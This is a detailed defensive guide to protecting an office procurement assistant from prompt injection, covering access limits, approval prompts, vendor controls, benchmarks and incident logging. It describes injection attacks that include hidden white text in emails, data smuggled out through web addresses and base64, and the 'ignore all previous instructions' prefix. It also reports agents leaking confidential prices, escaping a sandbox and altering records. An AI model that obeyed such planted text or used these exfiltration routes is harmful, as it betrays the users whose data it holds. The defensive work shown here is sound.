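### Separating reading from acting

The company can set up one assistant that reads mail and contracts and writes drafts, and another that prepares purchase orders but can't open the mailbox. An email that hijacks the first assistant can't create an order, because that assistant has no tool for it. This setup takes the buyer more time, since she has to copy part numbers and quantities from the first assistant to the second.

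The separation fails if she pastes the first assistant's whole answer into the second, because any hostile text goes with it. A safer method is a form with separate fields for part number and quantity, with software checking the part number against the catalogue. These fields leave no room for a paragraph of instructions, but somebody still has to check the order because the quantity could be wrong.

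### Issuing tokens for one task

The assistant that reads mail may still have a token for the buyer's whole mailbox and every contract she can open. If U is the set of documents she may open and T is the set the current task needs, an attacker who hijacks the assistant can reach all of U. A token for that task alone reduces his reach to

U ∩ T

For a reply to the bracket supplier, T contains that supplier's emails and contracts. In the merger example, the attacker can reach two or three contracts instead of 6,000.

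To get such a token, software takes the supplier's name from the buyer's request before the model has read any outside text. It then requests access to that supplier's contracts in the archive for, say, ten minutes. If the model could request wider access after reading the email, hostile text could trigger that request. The narrow scope matters more than the short time limit, because a hijacked assistant can use the token while it is still valid.

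Most of the cost is in development. If a mail service offers no permission narrower than a whole mailbox, the company has to write a small program that holds the broad token and passes on only requests that fit the task. For the procurement assistant's old ordering system, a similar program could hold the department's API key and accept only draft orders for parts in the catalogue, up to a set value. That program needs careful protection, and a mistake in how it matches suppliers' names could open the wrong contract.

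According to Help Net Security's *Google mandates MCP or CLI access for Workspace AI agents* (2026), each agent in Google Cloud gets its own identity and needs no shared or long-lived key. Outside agents that connect to Google Workspace must identify themselves separately from ordinary applications, which should let an administrator block an agent without blocking the employee's mail program. Google plans to add time-limited approvals.

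### Restricting outgoing connections

A default-deny rule blocks every outgoing connection except those to listed destinations, so a hijacked tool can't contact a server the company hasn't approved. Google Cloud's Agent Gateway, which sits between agents and other services, has such rules. OpenAI's coding assistant, Codex, has settings that limit which domains it may contact and which types of web request it may make, as OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) shows. An assistant limited to requests that fetch pages can still leak data, because the address of a page can contain stolen data.

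Someone has to maintain the list and check each request for a new supplier portal, while the people who need it wait. The work and delay encourage broad entries, such as a whole cloud-storage domain where an attacker can also rent space. A permitted site may also fetch other addresses, as Teams and Bing did in the attacks on Copilot.

The rule covers only machines the company controls, not the vendor's servers. It also won't stop an email to the wrong person, because the email leaves through a permitted mail server, so mail needs its own list of permitted recipients. If the company built the chat window, it can also display answers as plain text, which stops data from leaving through images.

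### Isolating code

Any code the assistant runs should run on a temporary machine that has no keys, shared files or network connection and is deleted automatically when the task ends. For the procurement assistant's price comparison, the machine needs only the suppliers' price lists and has to return only a table of figures. Hostile code could still falsify the table, but it couldn't steal keys because the machine holds none.

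Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxes as safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring. Developers under time pressure may make exceptions, such as a shared folder or a connection for downloading components. The isolation can also have flaws, as Copilot's did in ReLeak, so the company should block network access using controls both inside and outside the sandbox.

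### What human approval can catch

After these steps, the assistant can still take a few consequential actions, such as replying to a supplier. It can ask the buyer to approve them first, but how much this helps depends on what the approval request shows her and how often she has to review one.

A user can't judge whether to approve an email unless the approval window shows the recipient's full address, the exact text and attachments, and the origin of the request. For example, the window could show that the assistant added a paragraph after reading a supplier's email, and that the prices in that paragraph come from another supplier's contract. Software should take the address and text directly from the tool call, because hostile text could influence a summary written by the model. Showing the origin requires source labels like those in Fides, and many products may not have them. Approval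 should apply only to that exact message, so that any later change needs a new approval.

The best figures on how people handle approval requests come from coding. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 percent of permission prompts. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore also hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

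Office workers might not do as badly as the testers, who worked in a test environment with none of their own projects at stake. A buyer also probably understands a letter to her supplier better than many programmers understand an unfamiliar command. And Anthropic had an interest in the result, because it published the study to explain why it was replacing most prompts with its own automatic check. But none of this explains why testers refused less often as they saw more prompts.

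Frequent approval prompts also lead people to turn the prompts off. Anthropic found that 62 percent of users had at some point bypassed permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. Users seem to pay more attention when judging something larger. They rejected 39 percent of Claude's plans, compared with 3 percent of individual actions. Some of those rejections must have been about taste rather than safety, but they suggest that people do read plans. The buyer will therefore probably do better reviewing one complete reply than answering a prompt for every search.

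Software can handle some routine decisions. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands in the experiment, although nobody had designed those commands to fool it. When Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the check, it missed 12 percent of the attacks at first and 7 percent after Anthropic strengthened it. Rehberger's attack, designed for that system, succeeded much more often. *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a comparable Google feature, still in preview, in which a second model blocks tool calls that break a company's rules. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

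Even an inattentive approver can help detect an attack. If she has a 13.6 percent chance of refusing each hostile request, and her decisions are independent, the chance that she refuses at least one of ten is 1 − 0.864¹⁰, or about 77 percent. She will have approved most of the others, so her refusal helps only if it reaches the security team. For large purchase orders, a second person should check the order in the ordering system, without seeing the assistant's explanation.

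### Administrator controls in Microsoft 365 Copilot

One recent setting addresses the route that EchoLeak used. Administrators can stop Copilot from using external or untrusted emails to answer questions (Asböck, 2026, *Restrict processing of external emails in Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat*). The setting is in preview and is off by default. A company whose employees rarely ask Copilot about outside mail loses little by turning it on, but a purchasing department might lose much of what it uses Copilot for. Even with the setting on, hostile text could still arrive in a document or a link.

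For SharePoint sites that too many people can open, Microsoft offers Restricted Content Discovery, which hides a site from Copilot and from company-wide search. It is off by default and can't cover OneDrive, where employees keep their own files. It also leaves the site's permissions unchanged and doesn't stop Copilot from summarising a document already open in Word. On sites with more than 500,000 items, the change can take over a week, according to Microsoft's *Restrict discovery of SharePoint sites and content*. The setting originally exempted files the employee had recently used, but Microsoft (2026) announced in July that it would remove that exemption.

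An older control, Restricted SharePoint Search, limits searches to an approved list of sites. Microsoft's *Restricted SharePoint Search* notes that employees can still use Copilot with files they own or have opened before. Microsoft will retire this control on 31 January 2027. Orchestry's *Microsoft 365 Copilot data access controls*, a software vendor's blog post, warns that the content hidden by the control will then become discoverable again unless a company uses Restricted Content Discovery or corrects the permissions first.

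Administrators can also write data loss prevention rules that block Copilot from using certain content. Redmond (2026), in *DLP for Copilot Adds Custom Access Messages*, reports that the error message can now link to the company's own explanation, which may reduce help desk calls. Another setting controls who may upload advanced agents and plugins, according to Asböck (2026), in *Restrict who can upload advanced agents and plugins to Microsoft 365 Copilot*. A trusted employee can still upload a bad one.

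### Administrator controls in Google Workspace

Google lets administrators choose whether Gemini may search Gmail, Drive, Calendar and Chat. All four are on by default, and a change can take up to 48 hours. According to Google's *Control Workspace Intelligence for generative AI features*, turning Gmail off stops Gemini from searching the mailbox unprompted, but Gemini can still use an email the employee refers to or a document she has open. Turning Gmail off would therefore keep a planted email out of an unrelated search, but not out of a summary the employee asked for. The switches don't cover the separate Gemini app or NotebookLM, Google's research assistant.

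Customers with the Enterprise Standard and Plus editions can find many of these settings in one place, along with sensitivity labels and data protection rules. Google's *Securely manage AI and agent access to Workspace data* (2026) adds that some settings there are marked "Coming soon", so administrators shouldn't assume that they all work yet.

Agents from other companies come under separate rules. Administrators can let these agents write drafts automatically but require the user's confirmation before they email someone outside the company, change who can see a Drive file or edit data in bulk, according to Mynavi News' *Google Workspace、AIエージェントの管理を強化 Gmail送信やファイル共有に事前承認* (2026). Google's MCP servers and command-line tool enforce these confirmations, and outside agents must use one or the other from 1 February 2027. Until then, administrators should check how each agent connects. Google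 also plans to let companies block outside agents from chosen emails and files, but hasn't released that control.

Employees can build their own agents in Workspace Studio without programming. Google's *New enterprise security controls for Workspace Studio enable expanded collaboration use cases* (2026) lists separate controls for these agents' identities, access and human approval.

### ChatGPT and Lockdown Mode

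ChatGPT has separate controls for who may use a connected app, what the app may do and when ChatGPT must ask for approval. Where an app supports it, administrators can allow reading but not writing, and keep any actions added later off by default. Connected apps are on by default in ChatGPT Business, while new ones are generally off in ChatGPT Enterprise.

The approval settings range from requiring approval for every read or change to letting ChatGPT take any available action without asking, which is possible only for some apps. These settings don't apply to Workspace Agents, whose builders decide when they ask for approval. Some Enterprise customers can exclude Outlook emails with certain sensitivity labels, but the check doesn't cover labels inside attachments. For Google Drive, administrators can block a whole shared drive but not a single folder.

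OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode in February 2026 for a small group of people at high risk, such as executives and security teams, and extended it to personal and self-service business accounts in June. It limits web browsing to stored copies of pages, so ChatGPT makes no live request that could carry data to an attacker. It also disables deep research, agent mode and file downloads, restricts images, and blocks code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editor, from accessing the network. These limits don't depend on the model recognising an attack. However, search results can be stale or missing, and users lose several popular functions.

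According to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, the setting doesn't change memory, file uploads, conversation sharing or Codex's network access. In company-managed workspaces, it doesn't automatically disable connected apps, so the administrator has to choose which apps and actions to leave enabled. OpenAI advises against allowing any write action unless the administrator can confirm that an attacker wouldn't see the result. Adding notes that suppliers can read to purchase orders would fail that test. A hostile file can still cause a wrong answer, and OpenAI doesn't guarantee that the mode will prevent data theft.

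### Protections that only the vendor can change

Customers can't retrain a vendor's model, repair its sandbox or edit the list of sites its chat window loads images from. Gemini checks emails and files for malicious instructions and leaves suspicious ones out of its answers, but Google describes no administrator setting for this. Google also runs Gemini's code on isolated virtual machines and applies fixed rules to the links Gemini may open, according to its *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works*.

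The fixed rules work even when a classifier misses an attack. But customers can't strengthen them and may learn of a weakness only after the vendor has fixed it, as happened with Copilot, so it's safer to grant access as if one of these protections will eventually fail.

### The procurement assistant before and after

The table applies only if the company can put its own software between the assistant and its tools. If the company can't, it should at least keep the contract archive away from any assistant that can send mail without approval.

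| Part of the assistant | Before | After | Attacks that remain possible | Work that becomes slower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier emails | The buyer's whole mailbox | Emails from the supplier named in her request | False claims in that supplier's emails | Questions about several suppliers at once |
| Contract archive | Every contract she may open | The named supplier's contracts, for ten minutes | Hostile text in one of those contracts, which could distort a price check | Comparing suppliers, which needs a separate session that can't send anything |
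| Replies | Any address, without approval | Addresses on file for that supplier, after she approves the full text | Promises in her name that she approves without reading; theft of that supplier's own prices by someone who has taken over its mailbox | Every reply, which waits for her |
| Purchase orders | Creating, changing and cancelling any buyer's orders with the department's API key | Drafts from a form, through a program that holds the key; she issues the order herself | A wrong part or quantity that she overlooks | Every order; large ones also wait for a second person |
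| Price comparison | Code on the server that holds the department's API key | Code on a temporary machine with no keys or network connection | False results | Adding new functions, which developers must configure |
| Chat window | Outside images and links | Plain text | False information, or a web address that she copies by hand | Opening suppliers' web pages |

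## Testing an assistant and reading the results

The company can test its restrictions on the procurement assistant by attacking a copy of it. The copy needs the same model, tools, settings and permissions as the real assistant, but it should use invented contracts and a mail server that delivers only to test mailboxes. Each invented contract should contain a price that appears nowhere else, so that the company can find leaks by searching for these prices in everything the assistant sends out.

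1. Write down what the attacker can do and what he wants. For example, a supplier can email the buyer, has bought the same product to practise on, and wants a competitor's prices.
2. Plant hostile text everywhere the inventory shows he could put it, such as an email, an attached price list, the appendix of a contract he drafted, or a link that fills in the buyer's request.
3. Ask the assistant directly, as the buyer, to do what the attacker wants. If a permission stops it, the restriction works. If the model is just too clumsy to finish the job, a failed attack later is no evidence of resistance.
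4. Run the buyer's ordinary tasks with the hostile text in place, several times each, because a model's output varies from run to run.
5. Record every tool call and every change in the mail, contract and ordering systems, as well as what the assistant writes.
6. Run the same tasks without the hostile text, and compare how much work the assistant completes.
7. Save the hostile texts, and repeat the test after every change of model, tool or setting.

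The fifth step needs a precise definition of a successful attack. If software blocks a forbidden email, the attempted call may still appear in the transcript. Lim and colleagues therefore count an attack as successful only if something in the environment changed. The company should record blocked attempts too, because they show that hostile text hijacked the model and that only one control prevented the damage.

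### What AgentDojo measures

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the benchmark used for many published figures on defences, works similarly. It simulates an office, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank. Each has stored data, tools that read or change the data, and lists of user tasks and attacker's goals. Some fields, such as the body of an email, are placeholders that the software fills with hostile text.

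The researchers paired every user task with every attacker's goal in the same setting. The office has 40 tasks and 6 goals, which makes 240 cases, and the four settings together have

40 × 6 + 21 × 5 + 20 × 7 + 16 × 9 = 629

The benchmark has since grown to more than 900 cases, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026).

After each run, ordinary code checks whether the agent completed the user's task and whether the attacker reached his goal. Debenedetti and colleagues didn't use a language model as the judge, because text that hijacks the agent could hijack the judge as well. They report three measures:

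- benign utility, the share of user tasks the agent completes when there is no attack;
- utility under attack, the share of attacked cases in which it completes the user's task without harmful side effects;
- targeted attack success rate, counted per attacked case rather than per attempt.

A company needs all three. An assistant that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero but is useless. An assistant that stops work whenever it finds a suspicious email also has a low rate, but any stranger can halt the buyer's work by sending her such an email.

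AgentDojo's first scores, from 2024, are now outdated. When there was no attack, the best models completed fewer than 66 percent of the tasks, and attacks succeeded against the best-performing agents in fewer than 25 percent of cases. *InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024), an older benchmark, also has outdated scores. It combines 17 user requests with 62 attacker instructions to make 1,054 cases. Each case starts after the agent has received the hostile text, so the benchmark doesn't test whether the agent would have retrieved it. An agent running on GPT-4 followed the attacker's instructions in 24 percent of cases, and in 47 percent when the text began with an order to ignore all previous instructions.

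Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, probably because weaker ones often failed at the attacker's task. Addressing the hostile text to the wrong user or the wrong model also cut its success rate from 46 percent to about 23 percent. A low success rate can therefore result from a weak model or a poorly written attack.

### Tests that reveal lost work

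Some defences do well on AgentDojo because its tasks are simple. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks require the agent to change its plan partway through. Costa and colleagues' criterion, that the next step depends on what a document says, gives about 20. AgentDojo's documents also contain few harmless instructions, so a filter can delete every instruction it finds and lose almost nothing useful. In a real office, the same filter would delete a supplier's request to quote the order number.

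AgentDyn has 60 tasks and 560 attacked cases, set in online shopping, code management and daily life. Every task requires the assistant to revise its plan and includes at least one helpful instruction from a third party. The attacker can write only where an outsider plausibly could, such as in an advertisement on a web page but not in the page's main text.

The table shows results for GPT-4o, except for Meta SecAlign, which is itself a model. DRIFT is a defence that makes a plan first, then checks any departures from the plan.

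| Defence | Tasks completed without attack | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 56% | 38% |
| Spotlighting | 55% | 52% | 28% |
| Protect AI | 0% | 1% | 1% |
| PIGuard | 10% | 1% | 2% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 60% | 21% | 27% |
| DRIFT | 30% | 27% | 1% |
| Meta SecAlign | 55% | 53% | 9% |

The agent using Protect AI's classifier completed no tasks, but a vendor could make the classifier look nearly perfect by quoting only the last column. PromptGuard 2 seems harmless until there is an attack, when it discards the whole tool result, including the parts the user needs. CaMeL also completed no tasks, possibly in part because it needs policies written for each setting. *AutoDojo* (2026) gives that as the reason for leaving CaMeL out of its own tests on AgentDyn.

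AgentDyn measures lost work better than it measures security. Li and colleagues used one standard attack, which they concede is weak against the latest models. They also told the agents to finish every task without asking for confirmation, so the figures don't cover an assistant that waits for the buyer's approval.

A test of lost work should include risky actions that someone has properly authorised. *NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026) includes such actions in its tests of agents that help run computer networks. In each of its 130 scenarios, an agent reads text such as a fault ticket or a log and chooses one tool. Forty scenarios are harmless, 40 contain crude attacks, 40 contain plausible attacks such as a forged approval, and 10 involve a network change that someone really has approved.

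With no defence, the agents took an unsafe action in 82.5 percent of attacked cases. Blocking the tool for making changes cut this to 5 percent, but it also blocked every approved change. A better defence, which looked up the approval in a separate record, allowed all the approved changes and no unsafe actions. It stopped every unsafe action largely because the researchers assumed that an attacker can't alter the record. They also used small models of seven or eight billion parameters and tested only a single step. An equivalent test of the procurement assistant would mix genuine orders and replies with the attacks and count how many of the genuine ones go through.

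The wording of the attacks mattered too. When delimiters marked the untrusted text, crude attacks succeeded in 8 percent of cases and plausible ones in 28 percent. A company that tests only with attacks that openly tell the assistant to ignore its rules will probably underestimate its risk.

### Giving the attacker more than one attempt

All these benchmarks can understate the risk if the attacker gets only one attempt per case. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) had a language model play the attacker. It had up to 15 attempts and saw the defending model's answer and whether the attack had worked after each one. The defending model started afresh every time, as an assistant might when it handles a new email.

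The researchers had Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each attack all three models across 21 scenarios, in 945 contests. The attacker succeeded on the first attempt in 0 to 1 percent of contests. Within 15 attempts, the success rate was 7.9 percent against Opus, 9.5 percent against GPT-5.4 and 16.8 percent against Gemini, and the rates were still rising when the contests ended. The conference abstract by Jain and colleagues reports a slightly higher range, 8.3 to 19.0 percent.

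This rise doesn't prove that the attacker learned anything, since at least one of 15 independent attempts would succeed about 14 percent of the time if each had a 1 percent chance. A separate experiment on three scenarios gives better evidence. An attacker that could see its earlier attempts and the answers to them succeeded in 13 of 36 contests, while an attacker without that history never succeeded, although it also had 15 attempts per contest.

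The averages also hide large differences between tasks. In a follow-up with Opus as the attacker, a coding assistant held a previous user's password. Opus leaked it in 38 of 60 contests, GPT-5.4 in 14 and Gemini in 12. In another scenario, the attacker invented an authority to get a research paper accepted. This worked against Gemini in 47 of 60 contests, GPT-5.4 in one and Opus in none. The procurement assistant handles confidential prices and reads emails from people who may falsely claim authority, so its owner should look at both kinds of result before comparing overall scores.

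The scoring rule can also change the result. In a scenario about confidential compliance reports, the main rule checked one field of the answer and ignored refusals, and found no leaks by Opus in 15 contests. A broader rule that searched the whole output found the forbidden text in 11 of them. Some of the extra detections across the benchmark only repeated text the attacker had supplied, so not all were real leaks, and someone should read a sample of the answers by hand.

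Replaying saved attacks also has limits as a test. Jain and colleagues replayed 62 successful attacks three times against each model. The attacks worked again in 67 percent of trials against the model they had first worked on, but in only 12 percent against the others. If an old attack fails once after a repair, it may have failed by chance, so the company should run it several times. After a change of model, most old attacks may fail even if the new model is just as vulnerable to new attacks, so testers have to write new ones too.

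The defending models had no real tools in these contests, and most pairings had only five contests per scenario. None of the benchmarks in Chu's survey covers attacks that build up over several sessions. If an assistant has a memory, the company should test for these attacks by planting hostile text in one conversation, then starting a new one and looking for the effect there.

### LLMail-Inject: nearly half a million hostile emails

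The largest public test on email is a contest that researchers from Microsoft and other institutions ran in two phases between December 2024 and April 2025. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) reports that 839 participants made 461,640 submissions, which contained 208,095 different texts.

Participants wrote an email to a simulated user whose assistant could read her mail and send messages. The user then asked the assistant to summarise her recent emails or answer a question about a project. To win, a participant had to get the email to the model, past the defences, and make the assistant send a particular message to a particular address. In the hardest setting, the message had to include a profit forecast from another email. The table gives rounded figures for how far the emails got in the first phase.

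| Stage reached | Emails |
|---|---|
| Submitted | 371,000 |
| Retrieved by the assistant | 362,000 |
| Retrieved and not detected | 180,000 |
| Also caused the assistant to call the email tool | 7,200 |
| Also had the correct address | 6,100 |
| Also had the correct content | 3,000 |

Fewer than 1 percent of the emails succeeded. But attackers can send a company many emails, so the share of teams that eventually succeeded may be more informative. In the hardest setting with GPT-4o-mini, 60 percent of the teams that tried got past Microsoft's text classifier, 32 percent got past a language model that looked for injections, and 17 percent got past all the defences together. Across the first phase, successful teams failed an average of 89 times before beating the classifier and 506 times before beating the language model, though the numbers varied enormously.

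Attacks that got past a detector were also less effective. The assistant called the email tool for about 19 percent of the detected emails but 4 percent of the undetected ones. Wording that looks harmless to a detector is apparently also less likely to control the model, which is a good reason to combine defences.

The organisers strengthened the defences for the second phase, and nobody beat GPT-4o-mini when all of them were active. They changed several things at once, so the result doesn't show which change helped. It also doesn't apply to an assistant with fewer defences. When the researchers replayed contest attacks on other models, the attacks caused unauthorised tool calls in 58 percent of cases with GPT-4o, 47 percent with GPT-5 mini and 23 percent with GPT-5. The rate for Meta SecAlign was 32 percent, although it had stayed below 5 percent on earlier benchmarks.

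The participants knew which defences they faced, learned after each attempt which stage had stopped them, and were not penalised for failing. A supplier who emails a real buyer learns much less, unless he has practised on his own copy of the product.

### What small percentages mean

If a product has a 99 percent chance of blocking each attack and the attacks are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 attacks succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent.

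A perfect test result also leaves some doubt. Suppose the company combines ten ordinary tasks with six attacks, runs each combination five times, and records no successes in the 300 trials. If the true success rate were 1 percent, and the trials were independent, the chance of such a clean result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. The test therefore rules out rates above about 1 percent at the usual 95 percent level of confidence, but not lower ones. In general, the highest rate *p* still compatible with no successes in *n* trials is about

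p ≈ 3 / n

If an assistant completes 50 trials without an unsafe action, its true rate of unsafe actions could still be as high as about 6 percent. Lowering that limit to 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 such trials. Shayoni and colleagues report a limit of 1.58 percent for their defence, which allowed no unsafe actions in 240 trials, using a slightly more cautious formula than the one used here.

An assistant could pass all 300 trials and still have a 63 percent chance of being compromised by at least one of the next 100 attacks.

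Both calculations assume independent attempts, but real attackers can improve their chances by learning from their failures, as the experiment with and without history suggests. The company's 300 trials aren't independent either, because they contain only six different attacks. The 1 percent limit applies at best to attacks like those six and may not hold for new ones.

### Questions about a vendor's block rate

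Suppose a vendor claims that its product blocks 99 percent of prompt injections. The buyer should ask:

1. Which attacks did you use? Published attack texts are a weak test, because developers may have trained the model or the filter on them. The test should include emails that read like ordinary business mail, with the hostile text arriving through the sources the company will connect.
2. How many attempts did you make, and what does the percentage count? A rate per email can look excellent when many of the attackers eventually succeed. The vendor should give the number of different attacks, the number of trials, and the success rate after repeated attempts on the same task.
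3. Which tools could the assistant use? An assistant that can't send mail can't fail a test of theft by email. The model, settings and approval rules should also match what the company will get.
4. What is the false-alarm rate on ordinary business mail, and how much work does the assistant complete with and without an attack? The Protect AI result on AgentDyn shows how little a low attack success rate can mean without these figures.
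5. Did the attackers know the defence, and could they revise their attacks after seeing it work? Most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues tested failed against such attackers.

If the vendor can't answer, the buyer can ask for a trial account and permission to attack it, then run the test with her company's tasks and made-up contracts.

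## Detecting attacks and responding to them

Some attacks may get through even after careful testing, so the company also has to be able to detect them and clean up afterward. Past cases give some idea of what to look for, but accounts of them often fail to distinguish between planted hostile text, attempts to use it against particular people or agents, flaws that researchers have demonstrated, and losses that a victim has confirmed.

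### What people have planted on the web

In the same week of April 2026, Google and the security company Forcepoint both published reports on hostile text in public web pages, as Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* noted.

Google searched for prompt injections in Common Crawl, an archive that copies two to three billion web pages a month but leaves out most social media. It used software to find pages with phrases typical of injections, then used Gemini to assess whether each phrase was out of place, and people checked the results. Most of the early matches were harmless, such as articles about prompt injection.

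Many of the real injections were pranks, advertising or attempts to keep AI agents away. One site sent agents to a page that never finishes loading. Google found a small number designed to obtain data and several designed to delete the reader's files, but these looked mostly like experiments by individual site owners. The number of malicious injections grew by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives no counts, so the rise could be from 25 cases to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. It also didn't measure whether any AI system followed the injected instructions.

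*10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* (Sewani) describes ten pages that Forcepoint found by searching for similar phrases. One told agents to send $5,000 through PayPal, another to delete what may be a backup folder, and a third to hand over an API key. A fourth asked for a poem about corn. Sewani concludes that in every case "a real-world action executes", but he identifies no agent that acted and no victim. He may also read too much into some pages. The one that asks for an API key could be part of a hacking contest, since it also tells the AI not to reveal "the flag", the players' term for the hidden answer. Freestone (2026) wrote in *Indirect Prompt Injection Is Now a Real-World AI Security Threat* that Google and Forcepoint had both reported attacks on "production AI systems", which goes well beyond Google's evidence.

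*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) reports injections on 9,676 pages among 1.2 billion web addresses from Common Crawl, or about eight in a million. Including two further sources, the study confirmed 15,387 injections. Only 13 sought data, with nine asking for the developer's instructions and four for secrets. Another 157 tried to make an agent run a command, while about 4,100 tried to stop AI systems from reusing personal information or copyrighted text.

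The researchers also tested whether models obey such text, in 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised web pages. Smaller models obeyed it in up to 8 percent of trials when they received the page as plain text. The rate fell to between 0.2 and 1.1 percent when the page kept its structure, such as headings and markup.

All three teams searched for known phrases, so they would have missed an attack worded like ordinary correspondence, as EchoLeak was. They also searched public pages, but an attacker who wants one company's contracts would more likely email an employee. The small number of attempted thefts they found on the web is therefore weak evidence about the risk from email.

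### Attempts and losses

Some attackers send malicious prompts directly to users. Over 60 days, Microsoft (2026) found 50 different prompts from 31 companies in links emailed to users. Many were behind buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking one opened the user's assistant with a prompt already filled in, which asked for a summary and told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. All the companies were real businesses, including a security vendor. Microsoft doesn't report how often the prompts worked, but says that results varied between assistants and over time.

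*Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (The Hacker News, December 2026) reported that Alibaba Cloud had sent AI agents prompts asking for local data and the agents' operating instructions. The company called this an anti-abuse measure and said it would stop.

An attack on Amazon Q Developer, Amazon's AI coding assistant, reached customers' computers in July 2025. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) reports that an attacker used an overly permissive GitHub token in the build system to add code to the extension's public repository, and that an automatic process included the code in version 1.84.0. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-8217* (2025), an entry in a Spanish catalogue of software flaws, explains that the code ran when a user opened the extension and was designed to call Amazon Q's command-line program. A syntax error made the call fail,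 and AWS says the code changed nothing in customers' systems. If the call had worked, the attacker could have given the agent instructions as if the user had typed them. A filter for hostile text wouldn't have helped, because the attacker got in through the token.

The Cline compromise is closer to a confirmed loss, because people installed the altered package, but nobody has proved that injection gave the attacker the publishing token. For office assistants, most of the evidence comes from demonstrated flaws. The researchers who found EchoLeak, SearchLeak and ReLeak name no company that lost data. Gibney's *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run* reports a successful laboratory attack on a summariser with no defences.

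Several confirmed incidents involving AI agents had other causes:

- In Spain, an attacking agent logged into a company's network, altered personal records and reached invoices. Help Net Security's *Spain reports first data breach involving autonomous AI agent* (2026) notes that this account comes from the company's own notification to the regulator.
- At WorkOS, a software company, the agent that took customer records had escaped from a researcher's test environment, according to Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS AI Agent Escaped Sandbox, Pulled Customer Data* (2026).
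- At Meta, an engineer followed bad advice from an agent and exposed data to colleagues for more than two hours, ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* reports.

A company could lose a contract through its assistant and never find out, so the lack of named victims by December 2026 is weak evidence that there are none.

### Why an attack looks like ordinary work

A hijacked assistant uses the employee's valid token and calls the same services as usual, so security software that looks for stolen passwords, unknown devices or strange programs doesn't detect it.

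Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes an attack on the consumer version of Copilot in which a link made Copilot read the victim's Gmail, put the contents into a web address and open that address. On the network, this looked like Copilot fetching a page to summarise. The attacker could also have Copilot encode the data in base64, so that a filter looking for passwords would find only a string of letters and digits.

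Searching for the hostile text itself is also unreliable, because many matches are false. Khodayari and colleagues rejected about half of their 31,206 matches after checking them. When attacks are rare, even a much more accurate filter produces mostly false alarms.

It's often easier to look for the unusual activity an attack causes. WorkOS noticed its breach because of an unusually high number of queries to its customer records, five days after the first unauthorised access. A count of queries wouldn't reveal the theft of a single contract, but the procurement assistant's software could raise an alarm whenever a reply to one supplier follows a search that opened another supplier's contract. This rule works however the hostile email is worded. It would also flag some legitimate price comparisons, so the company should test it on a month of past records first.

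### What to record

Each run of the assistant needs an identification number that appears in every record, so that investigators can put the records in order.

| Record | What to store |
|---|---|
| Request | The full text, and whether the employee typed it or a link filled it in |
| Retrieved sources | The identity and version of each email, passage or page, who wrote it, and a copy of anything that could change or disappear |
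| Tool calls | The tool's name and all its arguments, including calls that software blocked |
| Token use | Which token the assistant used, for whom, and what it opened |
| Outgoing addresses | Email recipients and web addresses, including those the chat window or a server contacts |
| Approvals | Exactly what the window displayed, who approved it and when |
| Memory | Every entry the assistant saves, changes or deletes, and what it had read beforehand |

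Suppose the procurement assistant leaked a price before the company narrowed the assistant's access to contracts. The buyer had asked it to check the bracket supplier's email against the contract and reply. The records show the following.

| Time | Record | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 9:02:05 | Request | Typed by the buyer |
| 9:02:08 | Source | Email 4471 from the bracket supplier |
| 9:02:12 | Tool call | Contract search for the bracket supplier |
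| 9:02:17 | Tool call | Contract search for Northfield, a competitor |
| 9:02:18 | Token use | Northfield's contract opened with the buyer's token |
| 9:02:40 | Approval | Four-paragraph reply approved after six seconds |
| 9:02:41 | Outgoing address | Reply sent to the bracket supplier's usual address |

An investigator can work backwards from the reply, which contains a price found only in Northfield's contract. The assistant opened that contract after a search the buyer hadn't asked for. By then, the only outside text in the context was email 4471 and the bracket supplier's contract. The saved copy of the email contains a paragraph in white text about Northfield's prices.

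To check whether this paragraph caused the search, the investigator runs the same request several times on the test copy of the assistant, with and without the paragraph. If the assistant searches for Northfield only when the paragraph is there, the cause is fairly clear. The investigator then looks for other runs that retrieved the same email or a similar one.

A log of tool names alone would have shown one email read, two contract searches and a reply, which could be a legitimate comparison of contracts. The assistant shouldn't be able to edit its logs. Fuller logs also contain the attacker's text, so having another AI system summarise them exposes that system to the same attack, as GrafanaGhost showed.

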